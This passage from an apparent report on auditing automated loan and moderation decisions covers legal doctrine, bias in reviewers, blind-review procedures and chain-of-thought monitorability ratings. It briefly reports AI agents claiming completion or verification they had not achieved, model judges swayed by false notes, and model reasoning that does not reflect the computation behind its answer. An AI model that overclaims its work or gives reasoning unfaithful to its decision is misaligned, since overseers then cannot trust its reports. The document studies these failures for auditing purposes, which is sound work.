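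Admissions of failure seem more reliable than claims of success. In *AgentSWE* (2026), which compared the final reports of agents that build other agents with records of their work, all nine unsupported reports claimed completion. The records contradicted none of the 21 reports that admitted partial completion or failure. This sample is small, and even if one admission in ten were false, 21 reports would contain no false admissions about 11% of the time. But the pattern makes sense because training may favour responses that sound complete, as Yang and colleagues note. In the bakery's better record, "not found; searched the application folder only" therefore deserves more trust than "all folders searched" would.

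*Knowing When to Stop* (2026) found much lower rates of overclaiming. Coding agents marked their work as verified without adequate support in 22 of 510 runs (about 4%) in one arm of the experiment and 32 of 510 (about 6%) in the other. The reviewer was an AI assistant that could see the overall results, so the count was not independent.

A claim can be accurate and still give the reader no information. A desert forecaster who predicts a dry day every day is nearly always right. Similarly, if agents verify their work in 95% of runs and set the verification flag every time, the flag will be right 95% of the time, but a reader who already knew that agents usually verify their work would learn nothing from it. The flag's usefulness depends on how often agents leave it off when they haven't verified anything.

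### Reasons that would fit any case

Brandes read 25 platform statements from a form that asks for a reason and accepts any text. Brandes counted a text as generic if it would be equally true of any decision of the same type, on the same ground, on that platform. This definition is close to saying that the text has a likelihood ratio of 1.

Of the 18 statements that gave no reason why the item fell under the rule, 15 restated the ground or the category, described the process, or named no rule. The other three named a narrower rule but did not identify what in the item had broken it.

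Six more statements fail on the stricter reading, including one about a photograph rejected for a "Photo Quality Issue". That reason narrows down the problem, but a platform could attach it to thousands of photographs, and the seller still doesn't know whether the picture was blurred or too dark. Brandes adopted the stricter reading after seeing 13 of the statements, though before recording any grades, and so treats 18 as the main result.

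Brandes put the database's 396 platforms in random order and took the first statement listed for 2 November 2026 from each until the sample reached 25. Two statements came from later days because of database errors. Because the sample has one statement per platform, a small marketplace counts as much as a service that files millions, so the result can't be projected onto the more than 4.7 billion statements in the database. Nobody has repeated the coding independently. Brandes had expected most of the statements to explain how the rule applied, so at least the result isn't what Brandes set out to find.

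Generic text in an entry proves only that an outside reader can't find a specific reason there. The platform may still have had one, since these are only the public copies.

Organisations sometimes have reasons to be vague. *The benefits of specific risk-factor disclosures* used software to score the risk disclosures in American companies' annual reports for specificity. Companies with more to lose from revealing commercial information were less specific. A lender may similarly worry that fraudsters will use detailed refusals to learn what to fake.

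The same study found that the stock market reacted more strongly to reports with more specific risk sections, after allowing for many other differences between companies. This correlation doesn't show that the specific statements were true. But investors, who had money at stake, behaved as though specific text told them more.

### A duty to weigh everything

The lender's policy already requires the system to weigh all six factors, but that does not make the general claim unnecessary, because a duty to consider everything is weak evidence that anyone did. Dhami (2003), in *Psychological Models of Professional Decision Making*, tested this by comparing two models of how judges in two courts made bail decisions.

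One model followed the principles of due process, under which a judge should weigh and combine all the relevant information. The other was a simple rule that checks a few cues in order and stops at the first one that points towards refusing bail. The simple rule predicted the decisions better. Its cues were what the police, the prosecution and the previous bench had decided, and Dhami concluded that the judges were "passing the buck".

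Dhami found no significant relationship between the characteristics of the cases and the earlier decisions by police and prosecutors. This weakens the argument that the judges took the facts into account indirectly by following those decisions.

A more serious objection is that a model can predict decisions without describing how people make them. A judge may read every page, think about it and still decide as the prosecution wanted. Leiser and Schatzberg (2008), in *On the complexity of traffic judges’ decisions*, report another criticism, that this line of research gave the simple rule an unfair advantage by allowing it an extra adjustable setting. They compared the models on 639 cases from two Israeli traffic judges, building each model on part of the data and testing it on the rest. This time the simple rule did not predict best, but it came close with only a fraction of the variables.

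The second study doesn't refute the first, because it examined traffic sentences rather than bail decisions. Together, the studies make it plausible that a few cues account for much of what busy decision-makers do, but they don't settle how much other cues matter. Leiser and Schatzberg wanted to compare their models with the judges' own accounts, but both judges declined to discuss how they reached their decisions.

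Written reasons might have helped, but decisions about whether to hold people in custody before trial often have none. JUSTICE's *Remand Decision Making in the Magistrates Court* (2023) drew on 742 hearings and found that decision-makers rarely gave reasons, although the law requires them to.

The policy's six factors therefore give the bakery's reviewer a reason to look for six entries, but not to raise the starting estimate from 70% to near certainty. The bail study also separates reading a factor from basing the result on it, which the lease example treated as the same thing. A system may read the lease, and even quote its length correctly, while something else determines the result.

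### The argument over long lists

Asking for specific entries has drawbacks, and one of them undermines the whole approach. If reviewers criticise the lender for every factor that a record omits, the lender's easiest response is to mention every factor every time. The rate of false mentions then climbs from 8% towards 98%, and the list becomes no more informative than "all relevant factors were considered". The ear, nose and throat examinations in the emergency notes look like an example of this. Language models are prone to it too, as measurements in a later section show.

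Requiring a value, a source and an effect for each factor makes padding harder if someone checks the entries. The lender could pick a few rows at random each week and compare them with the documents. It should also let the writer enter "not considered", without penalty, for anything outside the policy.

A long list can also hide the factor that decided the case. One statement in Brandes's sample gives five possible reasons for a restriction. A keyword points to one of them, that the content was not in German, but the same statement records the content's language as German. Anyone appealing would have to answer all five reasons or guess which one applied.

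An accurate list of factors can still mislead. A judge in one of Dhami's courts could have read and listed every relevant fact about a defendant without mentioning that the decision followed the prosecution's request. So the form should ask which factors would have changed the outcome on their own. It should also have a row for any recommendation or score the decider received from another source, which for the lender might be a credit agency's rating or another model's estimate of risk. The answers are still the system's own account, but a tester can use them to decide what to change first.

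The remaining objection is that detailed records take time to fill in and read. New York State asks emergency departments to record whether each admitted patient has a job and, if so, how the patient travels to work. *Meaningless Use* (Guilherme, Iyeke and colleagues, 2023) argues that such a requirement takes staff away from their primary duties and makes them more likely to ignore the question or enter whatever completes the form fastest. A language model can fill in long forms without fatigue, but people still have to read its records, and ten extra rows on every refusal make the one important row easier to miss.

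Short entries for the minor factors help with this. The lender can also have software copy values and sources from the documents, which saves effort and avoids copying errors. But then a correct figure would no longer show that the model had read anything, because the software would have entered it either way. A reasonable compromise is to have the software fill in routine items, such as the oven loan, and leave the model to find and enter the facts that are easiest to overlook, such as the length of the lease.

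## How courts and regulators treat general claims of completeness

Courts have long had to assess statements like "all relevant factors were considered", often in immigration cases. For example, an official refuses someone protection and gives short reasons, and the applicant complains that the reasons don't mention an important document. The judge is in much the same position as the bakery's outside reviewer, except that the judge can also check the file to see what the applicant submitted.

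The rulings below concern public bodies and don't bind a private lender. They are still useful to a reviewer because judges have had to decide when a missing item is significant.

### Important evidence left out

The leading Canadian case is *Cepeda-Gutierrez v Canada* (1998). A refugee board had discussed evidence that returning would not be unduly harsh for the applicant, but did not discuss an important piece of evidence supporting the claim. The board wrote in a stock sentence that it had considered everything. The judge inferred that the board had made its finding without regard to that important evidence, and held that the "boilerplate" sentence did not prevent this inference, according to passages that the Federal Court of Canada (2015) quoted in a later case.

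The judge also found the inference easier to draw because the board had discussed other evidence. A board that describes no evidence may simply be brief. That excuse is weaker when the board describes the evidence for its conclusion but omits the evidence against it, and the omission is also easier to notice in a detailed record.

In the 2015 case, a family from Kosovo asked to stay in Canada on humanitarian grounds and submitted two reports by the same psychologist. The second focused on the mother's trauma and how returning might affect her. The officer's decision referred only to "the report". The government's lawyer argued that this meant the second report, but the judge thought it could equally mean the first and wrote that "a court cannot be left guessing" on such a critical matter.

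The officer had also mentioned the mother's post-traumatic stress, but only when assessing whether she would be in physical danger. He never assessed the psychological harm of going back, so the judge sent the case to a different officer. A lender's record has the same gap if it cites the landlord's letter only as proof of the bakery's address, with no assessment of how long the lease lasts.

The Ninth Circuit, the US federal appeals court for the western states, adopted a similar rule in *Cole v. Holder*. Cole, a former gang member born in Honduras, sought protection under the Convention Against Torture (Willamette Law Online, 2011). Under the rule, which the court later quoted (Ninth Circuit, 2024), "a catchall phrase does not suffice" if there is any indication that the immigration appeals board did not consider all the evidence. Such indications include misstating the record and failing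 to mention evidence that strongly supports a point ("highly probative") or could settle the case ("potentially dispositive").

The court still applies the rule. In July 2026 the Ninth Circuit (2026) set aside a decision because the board had neglected an expert report on a man's post-traumatic stress, caused partly by his son's attempt to kill him. The report was directly relevant to whether he had already suffered torture.

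### The presumption that the decider read the file

Courts usually start by presuming that an agency has considered all the relevant material, whether or not it discusses every piece. The Ninth Circuit (2014) described this as its normal practice. Under an earlier ruling, reproduced on FindLaw, a general statement may be enough in some cases where nothing in the record suggests otherwise.

In another appeal on FindLaw, the government argued that an immigration judge did not need to discuss a report on conditions in Mexico, because a general statement that all the evidence had been considered is enough. The court found no such statement in either of the decisions under review and granted the appeal. Including one might have changed the outcome, even though it would have proved almost nothing about what was considered.

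The presumption that officials read their files makes more sense as a rule about who finds the facts than as an estimate of how often officials do the reading. Judges who demanded proof that an official had weighed every document would end up finding the facts themselves, which is legally the official's job. An auditor hired by a lender to check its decisions has no such reason to avoid asking for proof. The auditor can also start from the lender's actual error rate, if anyone has measured it.

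The presumption also protects short reasons. In *Ozdemir* (2001), Canada's Federal Court of Appeal considered a Turkish Kurd's complaint that an officer had ignored three new documents: a lawyer's letter reporting the complainant's wife's account of a police visit nearly two years earlier, a village headman's letter repeating what she had told him, and a newspaper photograph of a demonstration. The court found that the letters proved little and the photograph proved nothing. It held that judges should not infer that an official overlooked evidence if it is weak, or if it concerns a minor point given everything else that supports the decision.

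The Ninth Circuit (2023) reached a similar result when an immigration judge failed to mention that a man's attackers had shown him a badge. The majority did not think the omission justified reopening the case, but a dissenting judge objected that the majority was demanding too much of the omitted evidence. Judges who agree on the rule can still disagree about which facts are important enough to trigger it.

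In the Australian case *Minister for Aboriginal Affairs and another v Peko-Wallsend Limited and others* (1986), Justice Brennan wrote that a decision-maker need not recall every detail, but must bring to mind the facts so important that nobody could say the matter had been properly considered without them.

### What an omission shows

An omission can mean that the decider never saw a fact, or that the decider saw it and thought it unimportant. *Minister for Immigration and Multicultural Affairs v Yusuf* (2001), a High Court of Australia case, deals with this difference most directly.

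Ms Yusuf, a refugee applicant from Somalia, told a tribunal that members of another clan had invaded her home and attacked her husband, and had later attacked her twice when she went shopping. The tribunal accepted that the two later attacks happened but found that her clan was not the motive. It made no finding about the attack at her home.

Section 430 of Australia's Migration Act required the tribunal to write a statement giving its decision, its reasons, its findings on "any material questions of fact", and the evidence for those findings. The lower courts ruled for Ms Yusuf, reasoning that the tribunal had to make a finding on every objectively material fact. The High Court allowed the minister's appeal, although Justice Gaudron would have dismissed it. The majority held that the section required the tribunal only to write down the findings it had made. Rebikoff (2001), in *Minister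 for Immigration and Multicultural Affairs v Yusuf*, notes that the ruling overruled a line of earlier decisions, including one by five judges of the Federal Court.

Ms Yusuf lost, but the judgment gave later applicants a way to challenge a decision over something its written reasons omit. The tribunal must set out its findings on whatever it thinks material, so a court may infer that it did not think an unmentioned matter was material. If the law made that matter relevant, the omission may show that the tribunal made a legal error.

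The Australian inference is weaker than the Canadian one and safer for a reviewer. Under the Canadian approach, the bakery's reviewer might infer that the system overlooked both the lease and the roadworks, when it had in fact considered the roadworks. Under the Australian approach, the reviewer would infer only that the system did not treat either as material, and would then check that against the policy.

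The majority added that the relevant considerations come mainly from the statute and much less from the facts of the particular case. By analogy, the bakery could object to the missing lease because the lender's policy lists it, but would find it harder to object that the system ignored a supermarket opening next door.

All of this depends on written reasons. The Federal Court of Australia (2002) heard a challenge to a visa cancellation in which the decider had signed a briefing paper but issued no notice of reasons. The court held that, without such a notice, nobody could show that the decider had failed to take the best interests of children into account. Deciders therefore benefit from not writing reasons, unless a separate, enforceable duty requires them to.

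### The working rule

In a later refugee case, the Federal Court of Canada called it "trite and well-accepted law" that an omission supports a stronger inference when the missing evidence is more important, particularly if that evidence contradicts the conclusion. The court was still considering such omissions in June 2025, when it looked for a "crucial omission" of evidence in another case and found none. vLex lists that ruling with *Smajlaj v. Canada (Citizenship and Immigration)* (2025).

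The rule fits the arithmetic of the lease example. This calculation keeps the invented starting estimate that the system considered a given fact in 70% of cases, and assumes for simplicity that the system never mentions a fact it hasn't considered. If the fact is minor, the system might mention it in only 20% of the cases where it considered it, so the fact's absence from the record lowers the estimate only to about 65%. If the fact could decide the case, the system might mention it 95% of the time when it considered it, and its absence lowers the estimate to about 10%.

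The calculation also shows that the rule can fail when a decider does not usually write down the important facts it considers. Judges have good grounds to assume that a tribunal with a duty to record its material findings will usually write such facts down, but this assumption should be tested before anyone applies it to a language model.

### What Colorado will require

Legislatures can avoid some of this guesswork by specifying what an organisation must disclose. Colorado's governor signed such a law on 14 May 2026, replacing the state's earlier AI Act. The new law takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a legal challenge by x.AI delays it (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency*, 2026). A federal court had blocked enforcement of the earlier law in April (Scace, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*, 2026).

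Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189* covers automated systems that materially influence decisions about individuals in areas such as lending, housing, jobs and insurance. It excludes content moderation, so it gives no rights to someone whose post a platform removes. After an adverse decision, the organisation has 30 days to send a plain-language description of the decision and the system's role in it. The organisation must also explain how to request more information, including the system's name and version and the types, categories and sources of personal data used.

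The bill does not expressly require the organisation to tell the applicant which factors decided the case. A lender could write "Our lending model recommended refusing your application, and we followed its recommendation", add the required instructions, and apparently comply. By 1 January 2027, the state's attorney general must adopt rules that clarify the notices, and those rules could require more. But the topics the bill suggests for them are mostly the data, the system's role, and how the notices fit with other laws.

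The bill does mention factors in its part on human review. An applicant can ask for a person to reconsider the decision, "to the extent commercially reasonable". That person must consider the relevant primary evidence available, must not default to the system's output, and must have enough information to understand the principal factors behind it. So the lender's own reviewer learns the factors, but the applicant learns only the categories of data.

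The record-keeping duty is similarly loose. For at least three years, the lender must keep whatever records are reasonably necessary to show that it complied. The bill's examples are version identifiers, lists of changes to the system, and documentation of changes made to reduce risks. The lender could keep all of these and still have no record of why it refused the bakery.

Only the attorney general can enforce these duties, and the bill creates no new right for applicants to sue. If the attorney general thinks the organisation can fix a violation, it normally gets 60 days to do so before any enforcement action, but knowing or repeated violators can lose this grace period. The grace-period provision expires in 2030. The legislature gave the attorney general's department $46,190 for the first year, assuming the work would need two-fifths of one extra full-time employee. With so few staff,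 the department is unlikely to read many individual notices.

Lenders also have duties under the federal Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its Regulation B. Colorado accepts a federal refusal notice in place of its own if the notice also meets the state's requirements.

### Three different duties

Logging events, giving reasons and naming factors are different requirements, but people often call all of them "transparency" when describing laws of this kind. The table is written as if each example applied to the bakery's lender.

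| Duty | Example | What the lender would have to produce | What it could show about the bakery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log events | The EU's AI Act, for high-risk systems | An automatic record of events | Possibly that the system never opened the landlord's letter |
| Give reasons | Section 430 of Australia's Migration Act | Reasons, material findings and the evidence for them | The cash-flow figure and its source; the roadworks only if the system thought them material |
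| Name factors | Colorado's rules on human review | Enough information for the lender's reviewer to understand the principal factors | That cash flow mattered most, though the bakery's owner might not be told |

A duty to name the principal factors doesn't require the lender to list the factors it failed to consider. The form behind the better record has a row for each factor in the policy, so it would expose the missing lease more reliably than any of the three duties.

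### The bakery's refusal under these rules

The poor record gives the reason "the application does not meet our lending criteria", which would fit every refusal under the policy. A judge applying section 430 would look for findings and evidence, and this reason contains neither. Giving only "cash flow" as the reason is little better. "The monthly surplus of $1,100 does not cover repayments of $1,250", with the bank statements as its source, would be specific enough to review. Any of the three reasons might satisfy Colorado's notice requirements as they appear in the bill.

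Suppose the lender adds "all relevant factors were considered". Under the American approach, that statement would help the lender until the owner produced the landlord's letter and pointed out that the policy makes the lease relevant. The lender would probably reply that the lease was a minor point, like the new documents in *Ozdemir*, because the weak cash flow was enough to refuse. This is reasonable if the cash-flow figure is a fair guide to the bakery's future.

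The roadworks are therefore the more damaging omission from the poor record, because they could explain the loss that pulls the figure down, and so they count against the main reason for the refusal. A judge might well infer that the system overlooked this explanation. That inference would be wrong, but sending the application back would still be sensible because the record contains no reason for rejecting the explanation.

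None of these rules would reveal that the decider used the bakery's postcode. Courts draw their inference when a decider omits evidence it should have mentioned, and nobody would expect the reasons for a refusal to mention the postcode. Using an irrelevant consideration is also a legal error in Australia, but written reasons reveal the error only if the decider names the consideration.

Colorado's law would not apply to the September 2026 refusal, and because it protects individuals, it might not cover a bakery that applied as a company. If the owner applied in their own name in 2027, they could ask what types of personal data the system used. The list might include "address", but every applicant gives an address, and the list wouldn't show whether the postcode changed the result. The bill leaves existing discrimination law in place, so the owner could still sue if the postcode had acted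 as a proxy for ethnicity. They would need evidence that the postcode influenced the decision, which neither the notice nor the decision record provides.

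## Reviewing the record without knowing the intended outcome

The judges in those appeals knew what the official had decided before they read the reasons, but someone reviewing the bakery's record doesn't need to. In a blind review, the reviewer writes down a judgement before learning the outcome or which outcome the lender wanted.

The order matters because a reader who starts from "refused" tends to look for reasons to refuse, and the bakery's thin cash flow is an obvious one. A reader who starts from "approved" might instead notice the five years without a missed payment. The reviewer also shouldn't know what happened later, such as the bakery closing six months after the refusal.

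### How a known result changes judgement

*Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003, a reprint of a 1975 paper) describes an experiment in which students in Israel read short accounts of unfamiliar events, such as a war between the British and the Gurkas of Nepal. Each account came with four possible results. One group did not learn the result. Four other groups each read that a different result had happened, which was false for three of them. Everyone then estimated how likely each result had been.

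Fischhoff made this comparison 24 times across six versions of the experiment. In all 24, students who believed a result had happened gave it a higher probability than students who hadn't learned the result, by 10.8 percentage points on average. In one version, the uninformed group gave the British a 34% chance of winning, and the group that read of a British victory gave them 57%.

The students also rated how relevant each fact in the account was, and these ratings matter more for finding dropped factors. One fact was that the British officers learned caution only after sharp reverses. On a seven-point scale, students who had read that the British won rated its relevance 5.8 on average, compared with 4.1 for those who had read that the Gurkas won. A reviewer who knows about the refusal may likewise misjudge which facts a good record should contain.

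Asking reviewers to disregard the outcome is a poor substitute for hiding it. When Fischhoff told another class to answer as if they did not know the result, the average difference was still 9.2 points.

Attempts to repeat this work have had mixed results, so the exact percentages deserve little weight. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an atlas of replications, lists one successful replication, with 890 participants, and two failed ones.

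The evidence is firmer for outcome bias, in which people judge a decision by how it turned out even when they know what the odds were. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, asked 20 students to rate medical decisions from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a man with a heart condition had an operation that would relieve his pain and add five years to his life expectancy but killed 8% of patients. On average, the students rated decisions 0.70 points higher when the treatment succeeded than when it failed. Each student saw both versions of a case, and many remembered their first rating and repeated it, which probably reduced the effect.

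In *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) repeated the heart case with 692 people, who each saw only one version. The average rating was 1.78 when the man survived and 0.68 when he died. Even among the 44 people who thought the outcome should not count, the average was 1.71 when he survived and 0.96 when he died.

Professional reviewers also judge care more harshly when the outcome is worse. Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991), in *Effect of outcome on physician judgments of appropriateness of care*, took 21 cases in which an anaesthetic had harmed a patient. They wrote a second version of each case that differed only in whether the injury was temporary or permanent, and 112 practising anaesthesiologists judged the care. Changing a temporary injury to a permanent one lowered the share of "appropriate" ratings by 31 percentage points, and the opposite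 change raised it by 28 points. The effect appeared in 15 of the 21 pairs.

Cooper, in *Mortality/Morbidity Committee Reviews International Safety Studies*, describes a related study in which pairs of reviewers agreed only slightly about the care when the injury was temporary. They agreed better about permanent injuries, but perhaps only because a bad result made both reviewers more likely to blame the doctor. A lender should therefore use at least two reviewers, and should not treat their agreement as proof that they are right unless neither knew the outcome.

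In both the student ratings and the anaesthesia study, the reviewers knew what the doctor had decided, and the researchers varied only what happened next. These studies therefore support hiding the bakery's later closure more directly than hiding the refusal. Forensic research bears more directly on hiding the refusal. *The effects of contextual bias on face recognition decisions* describes fingerprint examiners who had declared a match. When they received information suggesting the match was a mistake, they were likely to change their answer to "no match" or "cannot decide".

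A machine's score can have the same influence. In *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, participants compared a criminal's face with three possible matches. They thought a face looked more similar if they had read that the software gave it a high score, although the researchers had assigned the scores at random. None of the three was the criminal, but 74% of participants picked one. The lender should therefore hide its model's risk score along with the decision.

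### When a language model does the review

A lender with thousands of records may want a language model to review them, but suggestions can influence models too. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) describes two model judges that assessed the same database migration. Both inspected the database and confirmed that all 200 rows had been moved correctly. One judge had also received a false pre-screening note attributed to an expert. It deferred to the note and failed the work with a score of 0.70, while the other judge gave 0.99. One example doesn't establish how often this happens, but it shows that checking the facts may not keep a judge from being swayed by someone else's conclusion.

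Even a label can change a model's verdict. *The Silent Judge* (2025) had models compare pairs of responses with labels such as "new" and "old". The models preferred whichever response was labelled "new". Swapping the labels shifted GPT-4o's verdicts by 16% on one dataset and Gemini's by 4%. GPT-4o is now an old model, so its figure may not apply to current ones.

The model may also overlook faulty reasoning and consider only whether the final result is correct, a tendency that *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) lists among the biases of model judges. A judge with this bias would approve a bad record if the refusal it described was sensible.

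A model reviewer should start each record in a new session. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) points out that an earlier score can stay in the model's context as a tag on a revised document, a label from a previous stage or the result of the model's own last review.

### The procedure

The review has four steps, and the reviewer writes down the answers to each before going on to the next.

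1. The reviewer reads the lending policy and the case file, and lists the factors that should matter and which way each one points.
2. The reviewer reads the decision record with the outcome and any telltale wording masked.
3. The reviewer predicts the decision, gives a level of confidence, and names the factors that drove it, citing the entry in the record for each.
4. The reviewer sees the outcome and the full record, and adds any change of mind as a dated note.

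Someone other than the reviewer has to do the masking. The case file should contain everything the lender held about the application, including documents its system never opened. Without those documents, the reviewer would miss the landlord's letter too.

For the bakery, the first step produces a list of six factors from the policy, with the lease taken from the landlord's letter and the roadworks from the council notice. A reviewer who notices that the loss occurred in three months might lean towards approval. The better record then shows that sales began to fall in February, before the roadworks started, which counts against approval. The reviewer might now predict a refusal with moderate confidence and name cash flow as the main reason. The poor record shows only that the system considered four factors, so the reviewer has to guess from the file.

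Forensic scientists use a similar method called sequential unmasking. An examiner studies a fingerprint from the crime scene and writes down its features before seeing the suspect's print. After that, the examiner may make only certain changes and documents them, as *Cognitive and human factors in legal layperson decision making* explains. According to *Biased and Biasing*, the FBI's laboratory moved towards this approach partly because it had wrongly identified a man named Mayfield, and investigators found that circular reasoning had played a role in the error.

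Dror and Kukucka expanded the method in 2021 to cover the order of all the information an examiner needs. As *Evaluating the validity of testimony* summarises their rule, the examiner starts with the actual evidence and then receives the rest in order, beginning with whatever is least biasing, most objective and most relevant. A pathologist, for example, examines the body before hearing anything else about the case.

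Under this rule, the bakery's reviewer would read the bank statements first, then the owner's covering note, then the credit agency's rating, which is already someone's conclusion. The lender's record would come last. A reviewer who read that record first would see four sensible factors and might never think of the lease.

A forensic examiner loses nothing by waiting to see a suspect's print, because it doesn't show what the print at the crime scene looks like. But the loan reviewer sees the masked record before making a prediction, because the reviewer is partly trying to find out how the lender reasoned, and the record is the main evidence of that.

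Another forensic technique, the evidence line-up, may help detect generic records. In a line-up, the examiner has to pick the correct reference material from several decoys. A lender could give a reviewer the bakery's case file and five small business loan records, including the bakery's, with names, amounts and dates removed. If the reviewer can't tell which record is the bakery's, the reasons in that record are too general to explain the decision.

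### How a masked record gives away the outcome

The bakery's better record would reveal the refusal even without the word "refused", because it also contains the lender's reasons for rejecting a smaller loan, a warning that the decision does not establish insolvency, and instructions for the owner on how to challenge it. A record of an approval would contain none of this. Whoever masks the records should remove all such passages, or replace them in every record with a block of the same size.

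The tone of the free text is harder to hide. "Despite a good payment history" suggests a refusal, and "although the surplus is small" suggests an approval. Refusals may also be longer because the writer expects a dispute. Rewriting the text in neutral language would help, but whoever rewrites it, especially a language model, may change the facts. Deleting only the loaded words is safer.

The order of the fields can also reveal the outcome. If the system lists the decisive factor first, cash flow will tend to come first in refusals and payment history first in approvals. The lender can prevent this by always listing the fields in the order its policy uses.

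The effect column poses a different problem, because an entry such as "strongly against" is both part of the lender's reasons and a clue to the outcome. One solution is to have the reviewer predict the outcome twice. For the first prediction, the reviewer sees the values, the sources and the facts given as reasons, but not the direction or strength of their effects. For the second, the reviewer also sees the effect of each factor. If only the second prediction is correct, the reviewer needed to know how the lender weighed the recorded facts to predict the decision.

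To test for leakage, the lender checks whether a reader can predict the outcomes from the form of the records alone. It blanks every figure, source and factor name, but leaves the layout, the length of each entry and connecting words such as "despite". A new reader without the case files then predicts the decision in each of 50 records, half of which are approvals. Random guessing would give about 25 correct answers on average, and 33 or more less than 2% of the time.

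A lower score doesn't rule out a small leak. If the remaining cues let the reader guess right 60% of the time, the reader would reach 33 in only about one test in four. A lender with thousands of old records can run a more sensitive test by training a simple classifier on the blanked versions. It can also ask reviewers, before they see the outcome, whether they think they know it and which words suggested it.

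### The objection that blinded reviewers lack context

Hiding information may prevent reviewers from doing their job properly. *Decision-making at the crime scene*, a review of research on crime scene examination, notes that it is unclear how investigators could, in practice, examine a scene before learning about the case. It recommends, among other things, giving them the information in neutral language and having them record what they receive.

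The loan reviewer's job is easier than work at a crime scene because it is less urgent and the reviewer has the policy and the whole case file from the start. The procedure delays only the lender's conclusion and any signs of it, which the reviewer sees before finishing. If this information changes the reviewer's mind, the dated note shows which piece did so.

Baron and Hershey point out that an outcome can be legitimate evidence when the person judging a decision doesn't know everything the decision-maker knew, which suggests a subtler objection. If the lender refused an application that looks strong, it may have known something that isn't in the file. But a reviewer who assumes this while reading the record will fill a gap in the record without noticing. A reviewer who has the same thought in the fourth step will ask the lender what it knew.

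Part of the objection remains, because a reviewer can't decide whether refusal was too harsh, compared with offering a smaller loan, without knowing that the lender refused. That question has to wait until the fourth step. Anything in the file that reveals the outcome, such as a complaint letter from the owner, also has to be left out until then. If the lender sends out records only when applicants complain, the reviewer will correctly assume that most are refusals. Adding some approvals to each batch solves this.

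### Fifty masked records

In an invented example, a lender draws 50 records, 25 approvals and 25 refusals. One reviewer follows the procedure and makes the first of the two predictions for each record. She predicts 25 approvals and 25 refusals, and gets 44 right. A second reviewer, who has only the policy and the case files, gets 36 right. A third takes the leakage test and gets 27 right.

| What the reader has | Correct predictions | Accuracy | Kappa |
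|---|---|---|---|
| Policy, case file and masked record | 44 of 50 | 88% | 0.76 |
| Policy and case file | 36 of 50 | 72% | 0.44 |
| Record with its substance blanked | 27 of 50 | 54% | 0.08 |

Kappa measures agreement beyond what chance would produce. It is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Chance would give 50% here, so the first reviewer's kappa is (0.88 − 0.50) ÷ (1 − 0.50), or 0.76. The correction matters more when one outcome is much more common than the other. With 45 refusals out of 50, always predicting a refusal would give 90% accuracy but a kappa of 0.

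The first reviewer's 88% is hard to interpret without the second reviewer's 72%, which shows how well the policy and the facts predict the decisions without the records. The records account for at most the first reviewer's eight extra correct predictions, or 16 percentage points. The first reviewer can see from the records which facts the system relied on and how it interpreted the disputed ones, such as the roadworks. If the second reviewer had got 43 right, the records would have added almost nothing, even with the first reviewer's score unchanged.

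With only 50 cases, the gain is uncertain. A standard 95% confidence interval for it runs from about 1 to 31 percentage points. The first reviewer might also be better at predicting loans, so the reviewers can swap roles halfway through, with each judging 25 cases with the record and 25 without.

The same test can compare factor lists with general claims of completeness. If the lender replaced each factor list with "all relevant factors were considered", the masked record would contain nothing about the individual application, and the first reviewer's score should fall to about 36. The lender can check this by giving some reviewers the lists and others the general claim for the same 50 cases. Any difference in scores would measure how much the named factors help a reader work out the decision.

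The lender should read the six wrong predictions first. The reviewer may have made a mistake, the record may omit a factor that affected the decision, or the system may have given a factor far more weight than its entry suggests. The lender should also check the reviewer's reasons for the 44 correct predictions. A reviewer who expected a refusal because of the oven loan, when the record gives cash flow as the main reason, predicted the decision correctly but did not reconstruct the reasoning behind it.

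### Ratings by a language model

Blind review takes hours of skilled work, so an automatic version would be useful. Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues at Google DeepMind developed something close to this in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025). They wrote instructions for a language model to rate another model's chain of thought from 0 to 4 for legibility and for coverage. Legibility is whether a person can follow the reasoning, and coverage is whether it contains all the steps a person would need to reach the same answer.

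Their instructions illustrate coverage with a right triangle whose shorter sides are 3 and 4. The answer "I must compute sqrt(25) = 5" is perfectly legible but gets only 2 for coverage, because it doesn't show where the 25 came from. An answer that shows all the arithmetic but doesn't mention Pythagoras's theorem gets 3. On these scales, the bakery's poor record might get 4 for legibility and 1 for coverage.

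To check the ratings, Emmons and colleagues deliberately damaged good reasoning. Encoding the text or rewriting it in an invented language reduced legibility to between 0% and 50% of the maximum. Removing important steps reduced coverage, but the remaining text often stayed legible. They then used Gemini 2.5 Pro to rate five models on difficult questions in science, mathematics and abstract puzzles.

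| Model | Legibility | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99.8% | 99.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 99.9% | 97.9% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 99.7% | 96.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 99.2% | 98.1% |
| Qwen3 235B | 97.3% | 95.3% |

The few gaps the rater found would be familiar to a reviewer of loan records. Qwen3's reasoning sometimes seemed to conceal a guess at a crucial step, and GPT-OSS sometimes gave a final solution that didn't appear in its reasoning. A second rater, Gemini 2.5 Flash, gave similar scores, although Qwen3's legibility fell to 93.6%. Both raters are Gemini models, so their agreement doesn't rule out a bias toward reasoning from Gemini models.

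These high scores may not carry over to loan decisions. Emmons and colleagues chose questions so hard that a model has to write out its reasoning to solve them. They warn that on easier tasks the text may be a rationalisation unrelated to the real computation, and a model can refuse a loan without writing anything first. They also rated only correct answers, to avoid penalising a model for being confused, but a loan refusal has no answer key to check against.

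The rater is also given the final answer along with the reasoning. If it is given an answer of 5, it may overlook a missing step, although it detected many missing steps in the tests with deleted steps. A lender could adapt the method by hiding the decision and having the model predict it before rating the coverage. The model could then rate thousands of records and pass those with poor coverage to a person.

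Emmons and colleagues advise against training models to score well on these ratings, because a measure tends to lose its value once it becomes a target. They also don't claim to measure faithfulness, which is whether the text reflects the model's actual reasoning. In one of their examples, the model correctly calculates that a triangle's third side is 5, then rejects this because of an imaginary "Newton's law of triangles" and arrives at 2.92, yet gives 5 as its final answer. The written reasoning still gets full marks on both scales because it includes the steps needed to reach 5.

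### Correct predictions from false records

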